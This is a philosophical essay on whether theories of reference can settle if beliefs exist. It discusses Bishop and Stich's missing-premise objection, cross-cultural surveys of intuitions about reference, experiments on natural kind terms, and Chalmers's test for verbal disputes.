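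Cohnitz replies that this consequence is harmless. If "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen, anyone who says that dephlogisticated air exists is committed only to oxygen. The statement sounds absurd because we use a causal theory to decide that the phrase refers, but then use a description theory to interpret the statement, so that it seems to be about air that has lost its phlogiston.

Bishop objects that this defence makes scientists ignorant of what their own theories were about. For centuries, some physicists thought light consisted of waves and others thought it consisted of particles. If "light wave" and "light particle" both referred to electromagnetic radiation, the two sides had posited the same thing without realising it. Cohnitz answers that they still disagreed about its nature. He thinks a description theory would give a worse history, since it would imply that both sides were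 talking about things that do not exist rather than about light.

Part of this dispute disappears once we distinguish our words from Priestley's. The disquotation principle has the same word inside and outside quotation marks, so it applies directly only to words that we use and understand. Chemists no longer use Priestley's phrase, so we have to translate what he said on a particular occasion before we can apply the principle to it. If Kitcher is right about that occasion, the translation is "oxygen". We can then conclude that oxygen exists, which realists already accept.

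But this conclusion also gives the realist less than he hoped. Bishop points out that a theory of language can show only that Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" refers to whatever our word "oxygen" refers to. Someone who doubts that our own theories are true can accept this and still doubt that oxygen exists. The evidence for oxygen comes from chemistry. "Belief" needs no such translation, because eliminativists and their opponents use the same everyday word. They therefore cannot avoid the gap between reference and existence by saying that they are interpreting someone else.

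### Settling existence directly

Two replies in the 2009 volume on Stich's work, Devitt's *On determining what there isn't* and Jackson's *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference*, come from philosophers who think there is more to reference than the disquotation principle. Devitt nevertheless agrees with Stich that we shouldn't use a theory of reference to decide whether beliefs exist. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks we should do metaphysics directly, without going through semantics.

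Bishop's 2003 paper shows how one might do this for the ether. We assume that current physics is correct, list everything that physicists now use to explain light, and ask whether each thing on the list is the ether. If none of them is, there is no ether. It does not matter whether physicists have kept the *word* "ether", because the same thing under another name would still be on the list.

Cohnitz doubts that anyone can do this without a substantive theory of reference. Since we can't just compare vocabularies, he thinks we have to ask what the old word would have picked out and whether current theories contain it. Bishop had already answered a version of this objection. We have to understand the word "ether" to tell whether something is the ether, but we can understand it without knowing a *theory* of reference. People understood words for centuries before anyone had such a theory, and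 nobody could learn one without already understanding the words it is written in.

Bishop's answer is enough for the ether, because the things on the list are clearly not what physicists used to believe in. With belief, we may understand the word, look at a list of brain states and still not know whether to call any of them a belief. The direct method does not need the missing premise, but it does not guarantee an answer.

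If it gives none, a philosopher might return to looking for the right relation, perhaps the one that scientists need for their explanations. In his 2009 replies, Stich raises a difficulty for this idea that he had missed in 1996. Even if linguists were the only scientists who needed a relation like reference, leaving only one candidate, it would not follow that this relation satisfies the disquotation principle. The fact that linguists call it "reference" would not show that it does.

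Devitt's method of starting from clear examples helps supply the missing step. When he assumes that "cat" refers to cats and not to dogs, he is using an instance of the disquotation principle. He would reject any relation that did not link "cat" to cats, "pig" to pigs and so on. An obvious way to begin the argument that Bishop and Stich could not imagine is therefore to test the relation on words whose objects nobody disputes. But, as Stich objected to Devitt, a description theory and a causal theory may both pass this test.

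### Jackson's relation between words and thoughts

Jackson wanted to keep arguments from reference and find the right relation for them. In his view, people first have beliefs and other thoughts about how things are, then adopt conventions for communicating them through sounds and marks. Language is a code, and the reference of words is part of how it works. The relation that matters for questions of existence is the one that lets sentences convey what we think.

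This proposal comes closer to supplying the missing premise than the eliminativist or Lycan did. Suppose people use "There is beer in the fridge" to convey the thought that there is beer in the fridge. Then "beer" must pick out beer, or the sentence would convey a thought about something else. A relation chosen this way should satisfy the disquotation principle, because the sentence and the thought are about the same things.

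But it is hard to apply the relation to "belief" without already knowing the answer. To find out whether the word refers to Clouseau's inner state, we have to know whether the thoughts people express with "belief" are about states like his. Stich's reply that he could go through the eliminativist argument silently is therefore awkward for Jackson, because the silent argument contains no public words to which Jackson's relation could apply.

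There is also a disquotation principle for thoughts: something is a belief if and only if the concept of belief applies to it. This is just as obvious as the principle for words, but a philosopher who describes a causal or descriptive relation between concepts and things would still have to show that the principle holds for that relation. Jackson has therefore moved the gap from words to thoughts without closing it.

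### Has anyone argued this way?

Cohnitz doubts that Lycan or Kitcher ever gave the arguments that Bishop and Stich criticise. He thinks Lycan had other grounds for expecting psychologists to find an inner state at the end of the causal chain, and inferred from this that "belief" refers to something. Kitcher relied on modern chemistry for the claim that oxygen was in Priestley's vessel. Neither deduced that something exists from a theory of reference alone. The only person Cohnitz accepts as having argued from reference is Stich himself, who said that his early case for eliminativism worked this way. Even there, Stich assumed the theory of reference without stating it as a premise.

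This corrects a possible misreading of Bishop and Stich, but it doesn't answer them. Their second stage already includes facts from outside the theory of reference, such as what is at the end of a causal chain. They object to the next step, from the claim that "belief" refers to the claim that there are beliefs. The eliminativist denies that there are beliefs, so if Lycan concludes only that "belief" refers, he has not yet contradicted her. To contradict her, he has to take that step, whether or not he writes down the premise.

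Pinder (2016), in *Folk semantic intuitions, arguments from reference and eliminative materialism*, finds an argument from reference in Churchland's 1981 paper. Churchland argued that beliefs and desires may well not exist, because our ordinary concepts of them belong to a theory, folk psychology, that may well be radically false. Pinder points out that this follows only if the laws of folk psychology fix what those concepts refer to. Otherwise, beliefs could exist even if folk psychology were radically false about them. Churchland said that a theoretical term gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, so Pinder has good grounds for attributing this assumption about reference to him.

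Pinder also suggests a way to justify the assumption without deciding which theory of reference is correct for everyday words. Churchland could offer an *explication*, Carnap's term for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one chosen for a stated purpose. He could stipulate that, in a science of the mind, a state counts as a belief only if it comes close enough to satisfying the laws of folk psychology. The disquotation principle would then hold, by definition, of the descriptive relation for the new concept. If nothing comes close enough to satisfying the laws, there are no beliefs in the new sense. But whether this shows that there are no beliefs in the everyday sense depends on how close the new concept is to the old one. Someone who thinks that beliefs need not satisfy the laws would say that Churchland was no longer talking about beliefs in the everyday sense.

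### Would evidence about reference supply the premise?

Cohnitz also replies to Bishop and Stich more directly, arguing that no premise is missing because the theories of reference in this dispute already imply the disquotation principle. On a description theory, saying that something exists means saying that something fits the description associated with its name, and the name refers under exactly the same condition. On a causal theory, claims of existence and reference both require something at the other end of the name's causal chain. The principle seems to fail only when we use one theory for reference and another for existence. A theory could violate it, for example by allowing "Pegasus" to refer to a horse that does not exist, but neither side in the debate about belief has proposed such a theory.

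One can make the same point more simply, using only what Bishop and Stich have granted.

1. For every x, x is an F if and only if "F" refers to x.
2. For every x, "F" refers to x if and only if "F" stands in R to x.
3. Therefore, for every x, x is an F if and only if "F" stands in R to x.

Bishop and Stich accept the first line. The second line defines what it means for R to pick out the right things for "F". The third line, which is the missing premise, follows from the first two. So evidence that R is reference is also evidence that R satisfies the disquotation principle.

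A philosopher can be entitled to the second line before establishing the third, though Bishop and Stich could deny this. A chemist who has shown that water is H₂O does not need a separate experiment to show that H₂O fills the oceans, since we already know that water does. If she discovered that the oceans contained no H₂O, that would count against her identification. Similarly, a counterexample to the disquotation principle would count against the claim that R is reference, but a philosopher with other good evidence for the claim need not check every instance first. Cohnitz is therefore right that the gap Bishop and Stich describe is the need for good evidence that R is reference, and not a separate gap in the logic of the argument.

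How much such evidence could achieve depends on how strong it is compared with our confidence that there are beliefs. Suppose Ben is 90 per cent sure that the descriptive relation is reference for every word, including "belief", and 90 per cent sure that "belief" stands in this relation to nothing. The probability that both claims are true is at least

0.90 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.80,

and if both are true, there are no beliefs. Ben should therefore be at least 80 per cent sure that there are none. Anna is also sure that "belief" stands in the descriptive relation to nothing, at 95 per cent, but she is equally sure that there are beliefs. For her, the probability that both of *these* claims are true is at least 0.90. If they are, the relation violates the disquotation principle, so she should be at most 10 per cent sure that it is reference for "belief".

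Lycan reasons as Anna does when he says he is surer that Granny wants a beer than he is of any philosophical premise to the contrary. Cohnitz warns against assuming that everyone must reason this way. Someone might have strong enough evidence for a theory of reference to give up a conviction about what exists.

But it is hard to see where Ben's evidence could come from. Cohnitz reports an objection from Bishop, who thinks theorists have to test a theory of reference on easy cases, where they already know what exists. If so, they have another way of settling most questions about existence, and it is unclear why a theory of reference should do better with the few that remain. Cohnitz answers that the evidence need not come from judgements about existence. He adds that the few remaining cases may be the ones philosophers care about, and that the other method may give no answer there.

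More seriously, the easy cases do not separate the theories that matter. Two equally systematic theories of reference can disagree only about whether "belief" refers, though Cohnitz thinks this very unlikely. A description theorist can produce such a pair just by moving the threshold for how much of a theory must be true for its terms to refer. With Anna's weights, for example, "belief" refers to a brain state if the threshold is 60 per cent and to nothing if it is 70 per cent. Both versions imply that "Venus" refers to a planet and that the terms of a hopelessly false theory refer to nothing. They disagree only about terms whose best candidate falls between the two thresholds, and evidence from other words will not favour either.

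Cohnitz accepts a similar conclusion. He considers a description theory on which some claims about belief help to define the word, some do not, and others *perhaps* do. If something satisfies the definite claims but nothing satisfies those and the "perhaps" claims together, it may be indeterminate whether "belief" refers. An eliminativist who then declares that there are no beliefs is making a vague definition more exact in the direction that suits her, not deducing her claim from the theory of reference. Her opponent can make it exact in the other direction. Cohnitz says that they would need reasons from outside semantics to settle the matter, even if both were certain which theory of reference was true.

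## Whether people share the intuitions that theories of reference rely on

Mallon and colleagues call the usual practice of testing theories of reference against intuitions the *method of cases*. On this method, the correct theory for a class of terms is the one that best fits competent users' judgments about what those terms refer to in real and imagined situations. Philosophers who use the method have mostly assumed that competent users agree. Since 2004, researchers have tested that assumption by asking users for their judgments.

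### Gödel, Schmidt and Jonah

The logician Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and many people who have heard of him know nothing else about him. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had actually proved this, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. If John has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem, then on a simple description theory he uses the name "Gödel" to refer to Schmidt, because Schmidt proved it, while on the causal-historical theory he refers to Gödel, because the chain of speakers who passed on the name leads back to Gödel.

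Kripke thought it obvious that John is talking about Gödel, and almost all philosophers agreed, including most of his opponents. Some of these opponents, including the causal descriptivists, built more elaborate description theories to get the same answer.

In Kripke's version of the Jonah case, the biblical story may have grown out of tales about a real prophet, but nobody ever survived inside a fish. A simple description theory then implies that "Jonah" refers to nobody. The Jonah case is closer to a dispute about elimination than the Gödel case is, because people disagree about whether the name refers to anyone at all rather than which of two men it refers to.

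### A survey in New Jersey and Hong Kong

In *Semantics, cross-cultural style* (2004), Machery, Mallon and colleagues, including Stich, compared the intuitions of students at Rutgers University in New Jersey and at the University of Hong Kong. Psychologists had reported that East Asians tend more to classify things by similarity, and Westerners by causes. The researchers therefore expected the Western students to be more likely than the Hong Kong students to give the answers that the causal-historical theory predicts.

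Their final groups were 31 Western students from Rutgers and 41 Chinese students from Hong Kong, all of whom read four stories in English.

- John uses the name "Gödel", as in Kripke's example. Is he talking about the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic, or the person who got hold of the manuscript and claimed the credit?
- Ivy, a school student in Hong Kong, knows only that Tsu Ch'ung Chih first determined the times of the solstices. In fact he stole the discovery from an astronomer who died soon after making it. Is she talking about the astronomer or the thief?
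- German students learn that Attila drove out the Romans and founded Germany. The legend grew out of tales about Raditra, a gentle nobleman in what is now Poland, whose name slowly changed into "Attila". Nothing true about him is left in it. Is a student who uses the name talking about Raditra, or about a fictional person who does not exist?
- Students in Guangzhou learn that a nobleman called Chan Wai Man stole from the rich to help the poor. That legend grew in the same way out of tales about a kind monk. Is a student who uses the name talking about the monk, or about a fictional person?

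A student scored 1 for each answer that fit the causal-historical theory and 0 for each that fit a simple description theory, so scores for each pair of stories ran from 0 to 2. The table gives the mean scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Stories | American students | Hong Kong students | Is the difference statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two like the Gödel case | 1.13 (0.88) | 0.63 (0.84) | Yes (t = 2.55, p < 0.05) |
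| Two like the Jonah case | 1.23 (0.96) | 1.32 (0.76) | No (t = 0.49) |

On the Gödel stories, about 57 per cent of the Americans' answers and 32 per cent of the Hong Kong students' answers fit the causal-historical theory. The gap between the means is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a moderate effect. An earlier pilot study with 19 American and 32 Hong Kong students found a larger gap, of about one standard deviation. But the two groups overlapped a great deal, and the Americans were far from unanimous about a case philosophers had treated as obvious.

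Both groups mostly answered that the student in the Jonah stories was talking about the real man, even though everything the student believed about him was false. Machery and colleagues suggest that the stories may have been too long and complicated, or that people were reluctant to say a speaker was talking about nobody because that would be uncharitable. If charity explains the answers, people may be equally reluctant to say that "belief" refers to nothing, for reasons unrelated to how the word gets its reference.

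The spread of the scores also shows how consistent each student was. If all 31 Americans answered every question, only one distribution of scores produces the figures in the table. On the Gödel stories, 14 gave the causal answer twice, 10 gave the descriptive answer twice, and 7 gave one of each. On the Jonah stories, the numbers were 18, 11 and 2. If they had been guessing, about half would have given one of each. So most of the Americans seem to have had a definite view about whether a name refers when the story attached to it is false, but they disagreed with each other. The Hong Kong students were less consistent, with about a third giving one answer of each kind on the Jonah stories.

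Stich's 1991 argument requires that people have no intuitive answer about badly mistaken theories. The Americans' answers about the legends fit better with the possibility that people have intuitive answers but disagree. However, a legend is not a scientific theory, and the students were not given the option of saying that the question has no answer.

### If intuitions differ, does reference differ?

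In 2009, Mallon and colleagues asked what philosophers should do if intuitions about reference vary. Philosophers could stop looking for a substantive theory of reference, but then they would have no theory to argue from. They could also choose a theory on other grounds, such as its support for scientific realism. But if they accept a theory because it supports realism, they can't use it as independent evidence for realism.

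The remaining possibility is to keep the method of cases and accept that a word refers differently for people with different intuitions. Mallon and colleagues call this *referential pluralism*, and people who share intuitions about a set of cases an *intuition group*. Suppose Ben belongs to a group with descriptive intuitions about "belief" and Anna to a group with causal ones. Suppose also that folk psychology is badly wrong, but the causal chain from "belief" leads back to a certain kind of brain state.

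1. For Ben, "belief" refers to whatever fits folk psychology, so it refers to nothing.
2. For Anna, "belief" refers to the brain states.
3. So when Ben says "Beliefs do not exist" he speaks truly, and when Anna says "Beliefs exist" she does too.

This need not be a contradiction. If John in New York says on the phone that it is noon, and Jean in Paris says that it is not, both can be right, because each is talking about their local time. Anna and Ben would likewise be talking about different things. But then the eliminativist and her opponent have no real disagreement, and neither can use a theory of reference to refute the other.

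Mallon and colleagues think the pluralist's position is worse than this, because people do not know which intuition group they belong to. Two people might agree about Gödel but disagree about a case that separates two causal theories, so a theorist would have to test every speaker on many cases. Asking speakers which theory they accept would not help, because nearly every philosopher before Kripke accepted a description theory, yet many would probably have sided with him about Gödel if asked in 1931. The pluralist would therefore have to say that we never know whether two people disagree or are talking past each other, which Mallon and colleagues find absurd.

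Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson (2012), in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma*, reply that people can refer to the same thing in different ways. They imagine that in some parts of Melbourne "Gödel" refers to Gödel through a causal chain, and in other parts through the description "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Kevin, who doesn't know which part he is in, sees a sign saying "Gödel lived here". He understands it perfectly well, because the name picks out the same man in both parts. Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2013), in *If Folk Intuitions Vary, Then What?*, accept this but say it doesn't help philosophers much, because they tend to argue about cases where the two ways of referring pick out different things.

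Kevin's example makes the threatened confusion much smaller. Anna and Ben will usually understand each other when they talk about fridges, beer and Granny. They can also find out whether they mean different things by "belief" without testing each other on hundreds of stories. If they agree about every state of the brain and about which claims of folk psychology are false, but still disagree about whether there are beliefs, they have good reason to suspect that they use the word differently. But they can't appeal to the method of cases to show that one of them uses it correctly.

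Mallon and colleagues raise another objection to pluralism, which also challenges Stich's comparison between folk semantics and grammar. Linguists treat intuitions about grammar as evidence partly because people who disagree about which sentences are grammatical tend to speak different languages or dialects. But two Rutgers students with the same background, who seem to speak the same dialect, may disagree about the Gödel case, which is a reason to doubt that their intuitions are evidence about reference at all. If they are not, the surveys do not show that reference varies, but philosophers lose the evidence they based their theories on.

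### How much depends on the Gödel case

The Gödel case is only part of Kripke's argument. As Ichikawa and colleagues point out, he began with names for which most people have no identifying description. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist can't distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann by description, but still refers to Feynman when they use his name. Examples like this are enough to refute a simple description theory for most names. Kripke also accepted that a few names, such as "Jack the Ripper", get their reference from a description. On this reading, the Gödel case only helps to show that such names are very rare, and if Kripke were wrong about it, they would be slightly more common than he thought.

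In their 2013 reply, Machery and colleagues say they were criticising the method Kripke shared with his opponents and never set out to refute him. Even if the "Feynman" example refutes the simplest description theories, it does not show which theory is correct. A description theorist can say, for example, that a name refers to whoever fits the description that experts associate with it. Testing that theory requires a case in which the experts are wrong too, such as Kripke's story about Gödel. Causal theorists have a similar problem, because small changes to their rules for introducing a word and passing it on produce different verdicts.

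This reply is particularly strong for belief. People who use the word "belief" know many platitudes about beliefs, unlike someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist. Eliminativists and their opponents largely agree on these platitudes, but they disagree about what the word refers to if many of them are false. "Belief" is therefore more like "Gödel" or "Jonah" than like "Feynman", and the examples that everyone finds easy do not settle this disagreement.

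### What were the students answering?

Several critics think the question about Gödel is ambiguous. If someone sees Jones in the distance, mistakes him for Smith and says "Smith is raking the leaves," he is in one sense talking about Jones, although the name he uses belongs to Smith. Philosophers distinguish what the *speaker* refers to from what the *word* refers to, and Kripke's theory is about the word. A student who answered that John is talking about the real discoverer may have been describing what John had in mind. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood raised the related problem that the student may answer from the point of view of John, who thinks he is talking about the person who proved the theorem, or from that of the narrator, who knows about the theft.

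Ichikawa and colleagues propose a better test, taken from Kripke. Suppose a speaker wrongly thinks that Aristotle wrote *The Republic*, and this is the only thing she associates with his name. She finds a fallacy in the book and says, "Aristotle commits a fallacy here." Someone then tells her that Plato wrote it. If her name "Aristotle" referred to whoever wrote *The Republic*, her statement was true and she need not withdraw it. If the name referred to Aristotle through a causal chain, she should withdraw the statement. Researchers could test whether people in different countries withdraw such statements at different rates.

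One could ask the same question about belief. A woman says that Granny believes there is beer in the fridge, and then learns that folk psychology is badly wrong about how memory works. She uses "belief" as the eliminativist expects if she withdraws the statement, and as Lycan does if she stands by it and says only that beliefs are stranger than she thought.

Other researchers have tried to avoid asking people what a name refers to. *What is in a name (2018)* describes a test on 40 English-speaking children in the United States and 30 Mandarin-speaking children in China, with an average age of just over seven. The children judged whether statements containing a name were true, which depends on whom the name refers to but doesn't require them to think about reference. Machery and colleagues report that Livengood, Sytsma and two colleagues repeated the original survey in Japan and found that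 Japanese participants, like the Chinese students, tended to give descriptive answers. So the 2004 result was not limited to one group of students in Hong Kong. However, the replication kept the original question, so it did not remove the ambiguity in it.

### Experts and ordinary usage

Devitt thinks that if we use intuitions at all, we should prefer those of experts because they have better theories of language. The 2013 reply mentions evidence that experts' intuitions vary with their training. Linguists who study how societies use language or how languages change are more likely to give the descriptive answer about Gödel than philosophers of language and semanticists, who have probably read Kripke. The linguists' work may make them sensitive to the descriptions people associate with words, and the philosophers may have learned their intuition along with the theory it supports.

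Devitt denies that ordinary speakers are authorities on reference and would rather study how people use words. Machery and colleagues welcome this, since he is conceding that philosophers need to change their methods. But they doubt that he can avoid intuitions, because he relies on judgements about what other people are thinking, and it is hard to judge what someone is thinking about without judging what they refer to.

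The doubt is fair when an observer has to interpret a speaker's thoughts. It is weaker when people use a word in their own statements and the researcher records whether they say the thing it names exists. Devitt later ran an experiment of this kind on a term that resembles "phlogiston" more closely than "Gödel" does.

### Do catoblepas exist?

Elimination concerns terms for kinds of thing, and people's intuitions about these might differ from their intuitions about personal names. Machery and colleagues say it is risky to assume that only intuitions about names vary, and mention early results of their own suggesting that intuitions about natural kind terms vary even more.

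Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, describe experiments from 1996 in which Nick Braisby, Bradley Franks and James Hampton asked people about "cat" and other familiar terms. In one version, cats turn out to be robots controlled from Mars. Only 58 per cent of the responses in one experiment, and 76 per cent in another, matched the causal-historical theory's predictions. Many people seem to have contradicted themselves by giving the same verdict on two statements about a pet called Tibby: that she is a cat but people had been mistaken in thinking her a mammal, and that she is a Martian-controlled robot and so not a cat.

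To explain such answers, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argued in *Ambiguous Reference* (2016) that a natural kind term sometimes refers causally and sometimes by description, depending on the conversation. This *ambiguity theory* resembles Kitcher's view that Priestley's phrase referred to oxygen on some occasions and to nothing on others.

Their main example is the catoblepas, which medieval writers described as a kind of bull with scales on its back, a deadly gaze and a head so heavy that it always hung down. No such animal exists, but the descriptions arose from encounters with wildebeests. On a description theory, "catoblepas" refers to nothing and the term is a candidate for elimination. On a causal theory, it refers to wildebeests, so catoblepas exist and the writers misdescribed them.

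Nichols and colleagues asked some participants what the term refers to and others whether statements containing it were true. The answers shifted with the context, and some people accepted claims that appear to contradict each other. The researchers explain this partly by what a statement takes for granted. Someone who says "Catoblepas are wildebeests" seems to assume that there are catoblepas, which encourages listeners to interpret the word causally. Someone who says "Catoblepas exist" is asserting their existence rather than assuming it. A person could therefore deny that catoblepas exist and later agree that they are wildebeests without contradicting herself, because the word's reference had changed between the two statements.

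If "belief" works like this, eliminativists and their opponents may both be right in different conversations. A psychologist who lists the errors of folk psychology and concludes "So there are no beliefs" may be saying something true. A neuroscientist who says "Beliefs turn out to be patterns spread across a network" may also be saying something true, if the causal chain from "belief" leads to those patterns. Neither would have refuted the other, and anyone who wanted a single answer would first have to say how they were using the word.

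### Is the term ambiguous, or are people confused?

An ambiguous word normally has two established uses, and speakers can tell which one they mean. Someone who says "bank" usually means either a riverside or a place that keeps money. But Nichols and colleagues admit that in ordinary talk about water, it is often unclear that people intend one kind of reference rather than the other. They regard this as harmless because the two readings agree. "There is water in the Hoover Dam", for example, is true on both. Devitt and Porter answer that a word is not ambiguous if its speakers hardly ever mean one of its supposed senses rather than the other.

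They also cite a 2009 experiment by Jussi Jylkkä, Henry Railo and Jussi Haukioja, who let people answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no" to questions about kind terms. Only 17 per cent chose that answer. *Fake gnus! (2021)* goes further, arguing that the experiments give the ambiguity theory no support and that the standard objections to description theories apply to it too. It also describes Kripke's test for ambiguity. Because "bank" has two unrelated meanings, we would expect some languages to have a separate word for each. If no language has one word for water in the causal sense and another for water in the descriptive sense, that is evidence that "water" doesn't have two senses.

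*Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous? (2023)* reports a larger test, in which 600 participants read about newly discovered samples that looked and behaved like a familiar kind but had a different inner structure, such as a liquid just like water that was not H₂O. The experimenters used three types of question to test whether kind terms have two extensions, one fixed by appearance and one by structure. The answers did not confirm the ambiguity theory's predictions, which counts against the theory for terms like "water". The results are less direct evidence about "catoblepas", because participants classified a new sample rather than deciding what to say about a kind that scientists had badly misdescribed.

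Another explanation is that a kind term has one meaning that depends on both the causal link and the description, as in mixed theories, which Devitt and Porter call *hybrid*. *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference* (2012) extended the surveys from names to kind concepts, and Devitt and Porter report that most of its participants used both sorts of information. When the causal link and the description favour different answers, a mixed theorist can say that there is no fact about what the term refers to. This is close to Stich's conclusion, but here the reason is that people's rules for reference conflict, not that they fail to cover the case. Nichols and colleagues object that a term with only one meaning should not shift between two clear uses as the context changes.

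Devitt and Porter hoped that a better experiment would remove the conflict and support the causal-historical theory. They rewrote the catoblepas story to make the medieval writers "early biologists" who had seen wildebeests for themselves, and explained how each error arose, such as the writers mistaking rough manes for scales. They removed the deadly gaze because it might lead people to think of the catoblepas as a myth rather than mistaken science. Then they asked participants to write their own statements using the word "catoblepas", to avoid suggesting an answer.

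Devitt and Porter did not get the results they had hoped for. The participants' own statements again showed signs of both causal and descriptive reference, and in the follow-up tests people contradicted each other and themselves. Devitt and Porter concluded that no single theory is right for all natural kind terms: some probably refer causally, some by description, some in both ways at once, and some are ambiguous. They also came to doubt the experiments, including their own, because people who contradict themselves about a word may not have mastered it, and reading one paragraph is not enough to master "catoblepas".

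Their doubt applies to "phlogiston" too, since few people today use the word except to say that phlogiston doesn't exist. It applies much less to "belief", which people have used since childhood. But that difference in familiarity also makes answers about catoblepas weak evidence of what people would say about beliefs if folk psychology proved badly wrong.

Even with familiar terms, people can classify things differently without disagreeing about what the terms refer to. Cohnitz and Haukioja, in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, ask what kind of variation would threaten the view that what a kind concept applies to depends partly on the world outside the thinker's head. Two jewellers may disagree about a stone because one misread a test, and they will agree once they repeat it. Variation matters for elimination only if it remains after everyone has the same information about the kind.

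People's purposes can produce that sort of variation. In a 2020 study that Devitt and Porter describe, Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe found that people relied more on a thing's appearance when they classified it in a legal context and more on its inner structure in a scientific one. Someone who classifies in both ways knows the same facts each time. If she did the same with "belief", her verdict on whether beliefs exist could depend on whether the context was legal or scientific.

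None of these findings shows that intuition gives no answer, as Stich's 1991 argument requires. People usually answer when a researcher asks, but their answers conflict, between people and sometimes within one person. The exercise that Stich set his readers, in which scientists reject a theory's claims one at a time, would test his claim more directly. At each stage, a researcher could ask participants whether the term had referred to anything, with "there is no answer" as a third option, and how sure they were. If many people chose that option for badly wrong theories, the result would support Stich. If they confidently gave opposite answers, he would have to explain why the question has no answer even though each participant seems to have one.

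## What settles elimination if reference does not

Elimination could be "a matter of choice" in at least three senses, and only one of them would make it pointless to ask whether a concept was eliminated. It may seem to be simply a matter of choice if intuitions about reference conflict and no theory of reference has clear enough support for us to use it to decide what exists.

### Three senses of "a matter of choice"

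It can mean an *arbitrary choice of words*. An astronomer who discovers an asteroid may name it after her daughter or her dog, and neither name is more correct. Chemists were likewise free to keep calling oxygen "dephlogisticated air", as long as everyone knew which gas they meant.

It can also mean that there is *no fact, and any sharpening is allowed*. For example, people may call a man of 1.78 metres tall or not tall without misusing the word. If "belief" is like this, the eliminativist and her opponent may each sharpen it their own way, but neither may apply it to things that clearly aren't beliefs.

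Finally, it can mean a *choice for better or worse reasons*. A hospital has to decide what temperature counts as a fever. Nothing in the meaning of "fever" picks out 38.0°C rather than 37.8°C, so there is no fact about exactly where the line falls. But some thresholds are plainly better than others, since 36.5°C would count many healthy people as having a fever and 40°C would miss many infections. So even if Stich was right in 1991 that the meaning of "belief" leaves open whether the concept is eliminated, it doesn't follow that any decision is as good as any other.

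In all three cases, the choice doesn't change most of the facts. Whatever chemists call things, a calx contains oxygen, and charcoal removes it. The choice also doesn't change the truth of old claims that don't use the disputed word, such as the claim that heating a calx with charcoal restores the metal.

Claims that use the word "phlogiston" need more care, because the truth of "A burning body loses phlogiston" seems to depend on what "phlogiston" refers to. We can avoid this problem by replacing the word with a variable, as Lewis did. "A burning body loses x" is true of reducing power and false of oxygen. "x passes into the air as a separate material" is false of both. For each candidate referent, there is a fact about which of the old claims are true of it. The choice of a theory of reference affects only which candidate, if any, gets the old name.

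### How scientists have drawn the conclusion

In *Deconstructing the Mind*, Stich proposed studying how scientists have decided such cases. One would collect episodes in which they gave up a theory, see which of the entities it posited they kept, and look for principles behind the decisions that seem reasonable. He allowed that there may be no general principle, and that social factors may have decided some cases. According to the publisher's description at Powell's, a bookseller, he expected these questions to be settled by a pragmatic process in which social and political considerations play a large part.

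It is easy to see why he doubted that there is a principle. Scientists sometimes keep a term after giving up the claim most central to it. Physicists kept "atom", which comes from a Greek word for "uncuttable", after they had split atoms. Scientists also sometimes drop a term even though something in the new theory could take over the old object's role. In a lecture at Leiden in 1920, Albert Einstein said that space has physical qualities according to general relativity, and that in this sense there is an ether, though it has no parts one could follow through time. Most physicists accepted the same theory of space but went on saying that there is no ether.

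Those physicists had a reason, though their choice did not follow from a rule. Earlier physicists had thought of the ether as a medium that the Earth moves through, and keeping the old name would have suggested that it still was.

Social factors affected the fate of phlogiston too. In 1787 Lavoisier and three allies published a new system of chemical names that named each compound after the constituents they recognised. Phlogiston was not among them, so a student who learned chemistry in these terms could hardly state the older theory. This helps explain why the word disappeared so quickly, but it has no bearing on whether burning bodies take up oxygen.

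The history also shows only what scientists did, and they may have decided badly, so it can't teach us how to decide about belief unless we have some way to tell the good decisions from the bad ones. Belief is an unusual case too. A small profession can drop a technical term within a generation, but nobody could do that with a word everyone uses, including judges and parents.

Stich noted in 1992 that saying a mature science will do without beliefs is a much weaker claim than saying there are none. In *Method Before Ontology*, Tümkaya (2026) argues that the weaker kind of claim was always central. On this reading, Quine, Feyerabend, Richard Rorty and Stich were mainly concerned with how to revise, replace or retire psychological concepts under pressure from science, and any conclusion about existence came second.

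That is a helpful way to read them, but it leaves the second conclusion without an argument. Egan points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that quantum physicists have no use for the category of tables and chairs, yet nobody concludes from this that tables and chairs don't exist.

### Forbidding the disputed word

Before weighing reasons for and against a word, one should check that the dispute is about the word. Roughly, a dispute is *verbal* if two people seem to disagree about the world only because they disagree about what a word means. Carnap thought that many disputes in philosophy were verbal. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, thinks that more of them are substantive than Carnap did, but he also wants to find and dissolve the verbal ones. His paper *Verbal Disputes* contains a test for whether a dispute is verbal.

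1. Forbid both parties to use the disputed word.
2. Ask them to find a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If they find one, the dispute is at least partly about something other than the word. If there is none, it is wholly verbal, unless they have simply run out of words in which to state it.

Priestley and Lavoisier had a substantive dispute, because they would still have disagreed without the word "phlogiston". Priestley would have said that a burning metal gives off a material that charcoal also contains, and Lavoisier would have denied it.

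One modern chemist might say that phlogiston was reducing power all along, while another says that it never existed. If they stop using the word "phlogiston", they agree about what exists and what happens in every fire and furnace. They may still disagree about which claims mattered most to the old chemists, which is a question for historians, or about whether the word would help students, which a teacher could investigate.

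For belief, one also has to forbid related words such as "desire", "think" and "know", or the parties will restate the dispute in those words. Churchland and Lycan still have plenty to disagree about without them. Lycan expects psychologists to find a single kind of information-carrying state behind the behaviour that we explain by belief, and Churchland does not. One can also ask, without using any of these words, whether people's memories contain the separate states that Stich and Clark argued about. These questions are still open.

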